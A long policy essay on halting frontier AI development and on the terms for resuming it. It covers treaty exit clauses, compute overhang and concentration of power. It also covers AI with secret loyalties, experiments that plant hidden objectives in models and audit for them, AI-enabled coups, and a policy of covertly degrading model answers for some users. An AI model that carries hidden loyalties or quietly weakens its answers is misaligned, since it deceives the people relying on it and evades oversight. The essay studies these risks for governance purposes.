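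Finke looked at eight arms-control and environmental agreements, including the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris Agreement. None lists goals that, once met, would end the treaty for all members. They mostly set terms for a single member to leave. The START treaty of 1991, which cut American and Soviet nuclear forces, ran for 15 years and let either side leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had no end date but included a similar clause, which the United States used to leave in 2002. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered his government's ability to protect Americans from missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states.

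That treaty had only two members, so it ended when one of them chose to leave. A halt with the same withdrawal clause would last only as long as it suited its strongest members, and the state most confident of winning a renewed race would have the least reason to stay.

If drafters left out exit terms, then under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties the treaty could usually end only if every party consented, so any one member could keep the halt going indefinitely. The convention has an exception for a fundamental change of circumstances, which Finke thinks might apply if a country outside the treaty got a realistic chance of building better AI than the members have.

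### Finke's seven options

Finke grades the possible conditions on accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, in descending order of importance. An accurate condition shows that the danger has really fallen, even if companies are trying to meet it without making anything safer. Sovereignty is how free states would remain to change their minds. A verifiable condition leaves no doubt about whether somebody has met it. The last criterion is whether the condition has a good precedent in earlier treaties. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

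| What would loosen the halt | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
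| Conditions that a new body writes later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Preparedness here means both safety research and society's ability to cope with stronger AI. It is the only option with high accuracy, but it is also one of the hardest to define.

Several of the options would be easy to manipulate. If everyone expected a halt to end on a fixed date, developers could spend the time preparing to race. If it were set to end after a period without incidents, someone who wanted it to continue could cause an incident. Finke also doubts that years without incidents under a halt would prove much about what would happen without one.

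Finke recommends a five-year halt, with a right to withdraw over extraordinary events. During the halt, a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening it. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and "catastrophic societal developments", and the member states would have to accept them. If they couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. Finke borrows this design from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to do research before they committed to specific cuts. In Finke's version the restrictions would apply from the start, and only the conditions for lifting them would come later.

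This plan lets governments begin a halt before they know what safe AI would look like. But extending the halt also takes agreement, so a state that wanted to resume could apparently reject every proposal and wait for the five years to run out. That would favour whoever expected to win the race, at present probably the United States, and China might have to offer concessions for every extension. If the halt instead continued until everyone agreed to end it, the states that preferred the halt would have the bargaining power.

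### A condition about power

Finke's "catastrophic societal developments" might include a coup or a monopoly, but Finke doesn't say so. Finke gives rogue AI, the failure of military deterrence, misuse and unemployment as examples of risks that governments might want to reduce. According to Finke, Scher and colleagues propose "strong misuse and proliferation controls" as one of their conditions. Those controls could concentrate power further, because the surest way to stop a model from spreading is to let very few people have it.

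A power-related condition for resuming development could measure the three risk factors that Davidson and colleagues identified in their work on AI-enabled coups: whether AI obeys one leader, whether it has a secret loyalty, and whether a few people have far better AI than everyone else. Shares of computing power matter too, because they determine who can build the largest models once a limit rises.

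| Possible measure | What it would guard against | How a leader might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Months between the leading developer and its nearest rivals | A lead that can grow into dominance | Hide the best model |
| Gap between a company's internal models and those outsiders can use | Exclusive access | Report only some internal models |
| Number of people who must approve a change in what military AI obeys | An army loyal to one person | Appoint friends to approve it |
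| Whether independent experts can search models for hidden loyalties | Secret loyalties | Show them a clean copy |
| Largest owner's share of AI computing power | A sudden jump when the limit rises | Divide the chips among friendly companies |

Inspectors could check computing power most easily, since they would be counting chips anyway. The rule on military AI would be the hardest to agree on, because few governments would let foreigners examine who commands their forces. The leading states and companies would also have to accept tests they might fail. A strict limit on shares would require the few American companies that hold most of the world's AI computing power to sell some of it or wait for others to catch up. If they refused, the halt might never end.

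The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, addresses the distribution of power in its plan for ending a halt. In its *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, the group's recommendation, called Plan A, would begin with the two countries declaring their computing power and temporarily pausing all new training. After long negotiations, development would resume under a rule called Total Research Transparency. Frontier companies would publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, but keep the weights private. If one side disliked what the other was doing, they would discuss it and perhaps ban it.

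Publishing the research would make it harder for a company or government to plant a secret loyalty in an AI system, and would stop a leading developer from keeping its methods to itself. The authors claim that Plan A should appeal to everyone who worries about concentrated power, except those who would otherwise end up holding it. They therefore expect the leading AI companies to oppose it strongly.

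But people could lose power even if no developer gained a monopoly. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that in Plan A the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. The government would pay citizens a dividend, but they would have little bargaining power. A condition for resuming development that covered only companies and states would not address this. It could also cover whether governments still depended on their citizens for taxes and labour, or whether new laws protected the dividend from whoever was in office.

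### States, experts or everyone?

The leaders of the United States and China are the obvious people to decide, as in the draft treaty. Their agencies would have the best information, and a decision to continue the halt would not last long if either leader rejected it. But they would also gain the most from choosing when development resumes, since they could agree to wait until their own companies were ready.

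The United States might even make the decision itself. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wrote for the AI Futures Project that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate with China. Under this proposal, if China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing. It would then be judging whether the talks had failed while holding the lead, and a president who thought the country was winning might decide early that they had.

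Amodei wants a federal agency to decide whether to lengthen the waiting period before companies use a new model to build its successors. He also wants the government to follow a defined process when it blocks dangerous models, so that its decisions aren't arbitrary or secret. Lifland supports giving the government this power, but thinks officials will have to make contested judgements because the science of measuring AI risk isn't good enough. He would still rather trust officials than the companies, which have a stake in their own products.

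An expert council would have less to gain. Finke suggests it could estimate the chance of catastrophe over, say, the next 25 years, with and without the halt. But governments might not accept its answer, because they would weigh risks such as unemployment and rogue AI differently. The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved a published list of problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. That would be more objective, but the company with the strongest models might solve the problems first and so decide when development resumes.

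The council would also have to design tests that companies couldn't prepare for. Finke describes one experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful content, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Whether a system met a safety condition could therefore depend as much on who tested it as on the system itself.

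If all the signatories had to agree, poorer countries could demand a share of the benefits before development resumed. They would lose that bargaining power if the two leading states decided alone. But unanimity is very hard to get. If each of a treaty's 150 members independently had a 1% chance of objecting, there would be a 78% chance that at least one would object. Finke suggests letting a designated group of signatories decide instead if full agreement seems too unlikely. The leading states would presumably insist on being in that group.

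### A citizens' assembly

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), an essay by Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, proposes giving the decision on when to resume development to a global citizens' assembly. Its members would represent the diversity of humanity, and it would be independent of frontier laboratories and national governments.

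Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game theory problem from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who expects the others to leave will go after a hare. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do.

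If the AI race is a stag hunt, a government would slow down without being forced to, provided it had good reason to believe that its rivals would do the same. Landemore and Tang think this assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Evaluators couldn't reassure a rival government if the AI companies chose them and defined the risk thresholds they used.

It is less clear that the race is a stag hunt. A state that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance might prefer winning alone to a slowdown that everyone respected. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" suggests that some leaders see it that way. An assembly's assurances wouldn't change such a leader's mind.

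In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay published in August, Landemore explains how a worldwide process might work. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI. People would then discuss the results online, with AI systems moderating. Later, local and national assemblies would send their conclusions to a global assembly, which the United Nations could convene. Landemore describes the result as a constitution for AI. Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it would have no court to enforce it, but governments would find it embarrassing to violate.

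In 2022, Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss harassment in virtual reality, and Ireland and France have held national assemblies on difficult questions. But nobody has asked an assembly to decide something that the two most powerful states care about as much as frontier AI.

Landemore admits that chatbot users don't represent humanity, and that AI models could distort what people tell them. She cites an investigation by The Economist, which found that some models were more secular or more individualist than any society. The companies would also run the early stages of a process that might later restrict them.

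*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* recommends using assemblies for judgements about values and acceptable risk, but not for urgent technical diagnosis. An assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and later review whether they had acted legitimately. Its members probably couldn't tell whether a model had a hidden loyalty, but they could decide how much inequality of power people should accept. They would also return to ordinary life afterwards, and wouldn't control an AI company or an army. The US and Chinese governments could still ignore an assembly, so it would work better as a requirement they had already accepted than as a rival authority.

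### A single project that alone may continue

Governments could let one international project resume development while keeping the ceiling for everyone else. Finke argues that such a project could take as long as safety research required because it would have no rivals. Today's companies say they would like to move more slowly and spend more on safety, but each fears that the others would overtake it. The project's members could also restrict it further when necessary, and the public might have more influence over it than over several private companies. Scher and colleagues include a "globally-monitored AI development project" among their conditions for ending the halt.

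The objection to letting one project continue is that it creates the monopoly a halt was supposed to prevent. Even at today's pace, after five years the project would be 60 months ahead of every law-abiding competitor, the same lead the runaway company gained in the earlier example. Other companies couldn't legally try to close the gap. Whoever ran the project would, by design, have exclusive access to the strongest AI.

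Finke recognises that the project could become powerful relative to a single member state, and thinks governments would therefore be unlikely to create it. If the treaty also required a particular state to take part, that state could prolong the halt by staying out. The Baruch Plan would have given an international authority a similar monopoly over research on atomic explosives, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

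Supporters can reply that a monopoly answerable to many governments is very different from one answerable to a single person. The project could publish its research and let all members use its models. Finke mentions proposals in which states hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can stop it from running by withholding the keys. If the project's members held such keys, its director could not continue a training run against their wishes.

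These protections would help, but they would be weakest if the project succeeded. A key can stop a data centre, but not a copy of a model that someone has already moved elsewhere. The project's staff could refuse improper orders at first, but AI might eventually replace them, as Davidson and colleagues fear will happen in companies. The member states might also collude. If the United States and China dominated the project, all the other members could end up depending on them.

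Plan A instead proposes "multiple companies across multiple countries scaling slowly and safely" (quoted in Axios, *First look*, 2026). With several developers advancing together, none would have a legal monopoly, and each could watch the others. This seems safer if the main concern is concentrated power. But the joint body that decided which methods were too dangerous would still be very influential, since banning one company's best method could give its rival the lead.

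### A coalition that agrees only about stopping

Voters and legislators would have to support a halt before anyone could negotiate its end. In *Press Play To Continue*, a 2026 essay about the politics of a pause, Leicht argues that the safety advocates who want one wouldn't control what form it took. He wrote it shortly after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed their moratorium on data centres. Supporters of drastic action on AI variously worry about jobs, the environment, large technology companies, concentration of power and extinction. Leicht notes that such groups had worked well together to stop federal legislation, but writing a law requires them to agree on much more.

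He thinks safety advocates would lose when the groups had to compromise, because most of the others have bigger lobbies and more voters behind them. Safety advocates might get limits on the release of models but not on what companies do internally. The leading companies could then keep improving models that nobody outside could use, which would be a bad result for anyone worried about concentration of power.

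Leicht's argument applies at least as well to ending a halt. Someone worried about jobs might be satisfied with a generous dividend, an environmentalist with clean electricity, and a safety researcher with proof that AI obeys its operators. Politicians could meet these demands one at a time until too few people were left to defend the halt. Those who feared concentrated power might still be waiting for limits on who could command the AI.

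A broad coalition could also improve the conditions for resuming development. Safety researchers' plans mostly concern loss of control, so without other groups involved, the final terms might not mention concentration of power at all. Much would depend on whether the coalition wrote the conditions into the original law, while its members still needed one another, or left them for later. Leicht expects politicians facing an election to pass the popular parts and promise to deal with the difficult ones afterwards.

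### The jump at the end

A halt on training wouldn't necessarily stop companies from making and buying chips. The resulting stockpile, called an overhang, could let them train a far larger model than any before once the halt ended. Leicht thinks there is little overhang today, because researchers have tended to make breakthroughs as soon as chips were good enough to support them. If he is right, the halt itself would create most of the overhang.

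Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause would make a sudden jump in capability more likely. The amount of computation a dollar could buy had doubled every 2.5 years since 2006, and at that rate it would be 16 times greater after a ten-year pause and 256 times greater after twenty years. Developers could use all of that improvement at once when the pause ended, and one or a few AIs might gain immense power before anyone could correct their mistakes. Belrose was worried about AIs gaining power, but if the AIs obeyed their owners, the same jump would favour whoever had the most chips.

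Her figures include only better value for money, but companies are also spending more. Suppose instead that the computing power available for training doubles every six months. It would double four times during a two-year ceiling, so the first training run afterwards could be 16 times (2⁴) as large.

Tom Davidson uses a slightly faster rate in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. In the Plan A scenario, computing power grows about a hundredfold between roughly 2030 and 2033, doubling every 5.4 months. At that rate, it would grow about 22-fold over two years. This is a projection for a world that builds data centres quickly during a deal, not a measurement of current growth.

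Better training methods would make the jump larger. If their efficiency kept tripling each year, the same amount of computation would do nine times as much after two years.

| Assumption | Doubling time | Larger run after two years | With better methods too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips improve but spending stays the same | 30 months | 1.7× | 16× |
| Illustration above | 6 months | 16× | 144× |
| Plan A scenario | 5.4 months | 22× | About 190× |

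The figures in the last column are probably too high for a halt that also restricted research. Without a halt, the same growth would happen, but developers would release several generations of models along the way. Belrose worries that a halt would remove the chance to study each generation and fix its problems before the next one arrived.

The overhang also affects who is ahead. Suppose the leader has enough computing power for a training run of 100 units when the halt begins, and the follower has enough for 25. The ceiling is 100 units, and both companies' computing power doubles every six months. After a year the follower can reach the ceiling too. After two years the leader has enough for 1,600 units and the follower for 400, but neither may use more than 100. If governments then lifted the ceiling all at once, the leader's next training run could immediately be four times as large as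 the follower's.

Governments could raise the ceiling gradually instead. In the table below, they double it every three months.

| Months after the halt starts to ease | Ceiling | Leader could afford | Follower could afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,600 | 400 |
| 6 | 400 | 3,200 | 800 |
| 12 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 1,600 |
| 24 | 25,600 | 25,600 | 6,400 |

The follower could match the leader for the first year, and the leader couldn't use its full computing power for two years. Governments could examine the new models before each increase and stop if something went wrong. Belrose doubted that governments would be so patient. She expected a bitter political dispute over ending a pause, with pressure to lift it quickly as countries outside the agreement caught up.

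Limiting chips as well as training would prevent much of the build-up. But chips have many other uses, including games and scientific research, so Belrose thought such a limit would be politically much harder. A freeze on chips would also preserve each owner's current share. Governments could let only smaller owners buy more, but the companies that own the most would resist that.

Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach and has countries keep building data centres during the slowdown, partly so that secret projects have less chance of catching up with legal ones. Davidson compares this to stopping a fire outside a city while filling the city with dry tinder, because if the agreement collapsed, AI could improve much faster than it would have before. He adds, in the LessWrong version of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, that research methods would build up alongside the chips. Companies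 would have to publish new algorithms and a consortium would ban the most dangerous ones, so anyone who broke the agreement could use all the banned methods almost at once.

The main answer in *AI 2040* is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". The United States and China would build their new data centres within each other's reach, for example China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips to stop its rival from seizing them. *A short summary of AI 2040* reports that Thomas Larsen, a co-author, accepts that building more data centres is a good idea only if this threat is reliable, inspections work, and secret projects are a serious danger.

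That threat targets states that break the agreement. It would do much less to stop an American president or company from using AI against other Americans while the United States kept its promises to China. Research transparency would help more here, because rivals and the public could see what the leaders were building before they were ready to use it.

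## Could measures short of a halt prevent dominance?

Without a halt, governments could still make AI companies publish their research. They could also limit who commands military AI, send in auditors, or break up a company that grew too strong. A halt is worth its drawbacks and dangers only if milder measures like these would fail or come too late.

In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought democracies could use measures short of a halt to make the risk of AI-enabled coups very low, if they started work immediately. Their proposals address AI that serves one leader, AI with secret loyalties, and powerful AI that only a few people can use.

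### Orders that need more than one person

An army of obedient robots might be dangerous enough by itself, so a rule about who may command one would be especially valuable. Davidson and colleagues suggest two versions. An army could keep its ordinary hierarchy and put each junior officer in charge of a few machines, so that a general would still need human subordinates. Or it could let large groups of machines act together only if several officials approved their orders and a court had a chance to veto illegal ones.

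Suppose five officials must approve an order, and each has a one in five chance of approving an illegal one. If they decide independently, all five will approve about one illegal order in 3,000. But if a president has picked them for loyalty and each has a 90% chance of approving, all five will approve 59% of the time. How well the rule works therefore depends heavily on who appoints the officials.

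The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but doesn't limit how many weapons one person may command. Congress could set a limit, but the president could veto it. Davidson and colleagues argue that even powerful leaders have a reason to support such rules, because they can't be sure who will be able to seize power later. That might persuade a president who is about to leave office and distrusts the likely successor.

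Companies can also train AI to refuse to help with power grabs. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, under which they must not help anyone seize illegitimate control, even if Anthropic asks. But the document covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company can rewrite it. Davidson and colleagues also want AI to refuse to help plant secret loyalties in models. This is difficult because honest researchers plant such loyalties to practise detecting them. Davidson's group suggests logging this work and reviewing it later, or requiring several people to approve it.

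They put more trust in contracts, since a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. This was tested in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. A government with several suppliers can choose the one with the most convenient terms, unless the law sets the same terms for all of them.

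Davidson and colleagues want armies to buy AI from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's machines wouldn't be enough for a coup. This might not be enough. In Davidson's example, a plotter wins with 10% of the robots if the rest stand aside. If an army bought equally from three companies, each would supply a third of its robots. To keep each share below 10%, the army would need more than ten suppliers. Otherwise it would need machines that actively resist a coup, and somebody would have to define a coup precisely enough for a machine to recognise one. The suppliers would also need to use different AI, because a single company whose models designed every supplier's drones could plant a loyalty in all of them.

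### Looking for hidden loyalties

In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and had teams of researchers look for it. According to Davidson and colleagues, teams that could search the training data found it, and a team that could only question the model did not. They therefore want auditors to see a model's internal workings, its training data and, ideally, the code and the record of changes to it. They also want companies to split the training process among different teams, to store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places so that others can detect tampering, and to apply these measures to the chief executive too.

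Auditors have begun to get more of this access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, was getting "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of Sam Altman's promise to match Anthropic.

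It matters that evaluators work inside the company because tests just before release come late in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the problem behind that summer's attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier. A chief executive who wanted a secretly loyal AI could also avoid these tests by using a model that the company never intended to release.

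These evaluators have access by agreement, so a company could presumably end or narrow it when the agreement runs out. A company whose AI does the research might also get better at hiding loyalties in its models than auditors are at finding them. These agreements don't cover governments either. If an army trained its own models in secret, only auditors who answered to the legislature or the courts could check them.

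### Sharing the strongest models

Davidson and colleagues want companies to share strong AI so that no small group has it alone, but they don't want to make everything public. How widely a company should share depends on the ability in question:

| Ability | Who should have it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy, persuasion and political advice | The public, where possible | Opponents can use it to answer a leader |
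| Hacking | People who defend critical systems, then others | They can fix weaknesses first |
| AI research | Many staff, auditors and evaluators | They can spot a planted loyalty |
| Weapons design | A few people, with several government bodies overseeing them | It is too dangerous to publish |

For strategic AI that is too risky to publish, some propose giving board members, employees, auditors and legislators from several parties the same access as the head of state and the AI company's executives. Current practice comes closest to this in hacking, where Anthropic has given its restricted models to many organisations that defend important systems. But the company or the administration chooses those organisations, and outsiders can't tell whether Congress gets any access.

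Access through a company's service also depends on the company's honesty. Konwinski describes a policy under which Anthropic could quietly weaken its model's answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. A legislator who relied on a company's service to investigate that company would need a way to check that the model's answers had not been weakened.

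### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for AI rules, which would turn some of these voluntary steps into law (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block the release or internal use of a dangerous one. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and another rule would moderate the pace of the whole industry.

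The speed limit would do the most against a lead that compounds. Suppose AI research sped up until a company could build a new generation of models every month, with each generation helping to build the next. Without a limit, the company would produce twelve generations a year. If it had to wait 14 days before using each new model for research, as Anthropic now does, it would produce about eight, and with Amodei's 60 to 90 days, three or four. The wait slows a company most when its research is fastest, which is also when its lead would otherwise grow most quickly.

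A company could try to evade the rule by improving its models in steps too small to count, or by continuing the research with older models. The rule might also not cover the government. If a president moved frontier AI into a military laboratory and exempted it, the rule would slow the companies while the state pulled ahead of them. The authority to block models would also restrain companies while giving the government more power. None of the five principles limits what a president may do with AI once he has it.

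Some of these measures are already law in California and New York, which require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, describes the FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group in the House introduced in July and whose full name mentions independent evaluation and reporting. Amodei wants any federal law to let states go further in most areas, and wants companies to stay liable for harm even when they comply, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

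Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto any regulation they passed, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Another professor, Shobita Parthasarathy, thought Republicans might cooperate after seeing how inaction had hurt them.

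Even a law that passed would need people and methods that don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposed framework, found that the framework described how state laws would be overridden in far more detail than how AI would be measured or who would assess it. Meanwhile, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year. If this pace continued, AI that can now complete 27-hour tasks would be able to complete tasks of nearly seven working weeks by late 2027.

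### Breaking up the leaders

Antitrust law is already in place. The Sherman Act forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by shutting out competitors, but a company may lawfully win one by having the best product. So a developer would not break the law merely by using its own AI to pull five years ahead of its rivals.

The courts are also slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020. A judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken the law. A year later he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share some data with competitors. The Federal Trade Commission sued Meta in December 2020 and lost in November 2025. During a case this long, a company whose AI had sped up its research tenfold could make progress that would otherwise have taken decades.

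An antitrust case brought too late might even provoke the power grab it was meant to prevent. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, the government tries to break up a company that has already automated its factories, and the chief executive has his robots build tiny drones to neutralise the country's leaders. Antitrust officials would do better to act while the companies still need people, for example by blocking mergers and exclusive deals for chips. Davidson and colleagues would also discourage AI companies from designing their own chips, and encourage separate companies to adapt and sell their models.

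Antitrust law wouldn't restrain the federal government, because the Sherman Act doesn't apply to it. The law could stop two AI companies from merging, but it couldn't stop a president from combining them into a national project. The officials who enforce it also answer to the president, who could direct them against a company he disliked and away from one he favoured.

### Publishing the weights

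A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, weaken them for some users or switch them off on a government's orders. Open release therefore gives citizens some protection from governments as well as companies. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the website fast.ai, argues that if AI could become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, regulating the models themselves might create an imbalance of power severe enough to destroy society.

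American law doesn't require companies to publish weights, and those that do can stop whenever they like. Open models are also some months behind the best that companies sell, and they help less if others have far more chips. If a government and its opponents had the same model, but the government had a thousand times as much computing power, it could run a thousand times as many copies.

The main objection to open weights is that they could help people make weapons. Users can train the safeguards out of an open model, and nobody can recall it after its release. That makes the selective sharing in the table above very hard with open weights. Anthropic can sell one version of a model to the public and another to vetted biologists because both run on computers it controls. If it published the weights, everyone would get the biology abilities as well. A developer could wait to publish the weights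 until defenders had fixed the weaknesses the model could exploit, but that works better for software than for disease, because a software company can send out a patch in a day.

### Can competing developers keep one another in check?

The strongest case against a halt is that continued development may itself be a safeguard. A company can overpower everyone else only if it is far ahead, which is unlikely when several strong developers are at a similar level. Davidson and colleagues point out that AI from one such developer can also monitor AI from another in sensitive settings. If there is only one developer, there may be no outsider who knows enough to find a hidden loyalty in its models. A developer with competitors also has a commercial reason to sell its best models, whereas a monopolist could keep them to itself.

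Competition among AI companies is a check that doesn't depend on an inspectorate, a treaty or an honest president. It also keeps defences improving, and Amodei expects well-built AI to be one of the best tools against careless or malicious AI. The record so far supports the argument, since leads have been short, rivals have copied most breakthroughs, and no company has been able to dictate terms to the rest.

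Writing about centralisation in 2023, the AI researcher Quintin Pope accepted part of this case. Running a model costs far less than training it, so a skill that one model has learned can quickly become cheap for everybody. He worried that politicians would compete to control any official panel with the power to approve uses of AI. But he didn't think competition would be enough by itself. He expected AI to favour large, rich organisations, because bigger models are better and AIs are much easier to control than employees. He also thought a pause that bound all the leading companies equally would very likely reduce centralisation by letting others catch up, but one that bound only half of them would probably increase it.

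Windows on Theory also warns that the few organisations able to afford the largest systems might capture all the value they produce. The balance among those few depends on their leads staying short, which has become less certain, and a lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster. In November METR found that AI was helping Anthropic improve its models nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

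More developers also mean more chances for a dangerous capability to leak. If each developer with a model that can help design a biological weapon had a 2% chance each year of losing control of it, through theft or carelessness, the chance of at least one such loss would be about 10% a year with five developers and about 33% with twenty. A balance among companies doesn't help much against this, because a terrorist group with a stolen model isn't trying to win a market or avoid retaliation.

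Competition also checks companies better than it checks governments. Pope thought AI at the level of GPT-4, a 2023 model, was probably already good enough to search people's messages for forbidden opinions. Rival suppliers would not stop a government from doing this, and might compete to provide the AI.

### A short halt to install the safeguards

If these measures are promising but slow, a short halt could give them time. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who hadn't taken a side, introduced Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* by noting that a slowdown could "conceivably buy us time to take other precautions". Many supporters of pacing want something milder than a halt. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, who signed the July letter, wanted only a temporary slowdown to a pace "still much faster than even today's rate". A halt meant to buy time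 could stop the training of stronger models, and the use of the newest ones to design successors, while leaving existing services and safety research alone.

Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run by at least six weeks is a small trial of the idea. The Straits Times reports that the delay helped the company move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its systems. That is a lot of work for a short delay, though some of it would probably have happened anyway. None of it limited the power of Anthropic's own leaders.

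A halt could also increase support for the safeguards. At present, a company or president who dislikes them can wait, because development continues while Congress argues. If development could resume only once the safeguards were in place, the people most eager to continue would have a reason to help install them. A halt that ended on a fixed date would not give them that reason.

By the end of such a halt, these safeguards would have to be in place:

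| Danger | What would have to be in place | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| An army that obeys one person | A law that stops any one person from commanding a large force of machines | Congress and the president |
| Hidden loyalties | Auditors who regularly find the loyalties that testers plant for practice | Companies and researchers |
| Models that only a few people can use | Evaluators with a legal right to see every internal model, and access for legislators from both parties | Congress |
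| A lead that feeds on itself | A compulsory wait before new models help to build their successors, which also binds government projects | Congress, and Beijing for China |
| Dependence on one supplier | Military contracts with several companies that use different models, on the same legal terms | Congress and the Pentagon |

The evaluators should start work when the halt begins, because companies would still have their strongest internal models throughout it. They would also need to be able to publish their main findings without the companies' consent.

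A year might be enough for the contracts and the access rules, since both build on things companies already do. It is much harder to predict how long research on hidden loyalties would take. Auditors might learn to find loyalties that today's researchers plant and still miss one that a stronger AI had hidden. If the halt had to last until they could find every such loyalty, it might never end. Lawmakers could instead require auditors to pass a demanding test on existing models, and to repeat it each time developers trained a stronger one.

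The law on military command would probably be the hardest to pass, because the president would give up power by signing it. Congress could refuse to let development resume until he signed, but only if the halt was a law he couldn't lift alone. Few presidents would sign a halt on those terms unless a frightening incident had made refusing look worse. If the United States halted alone, Congress would have only about seven months before China caught up.
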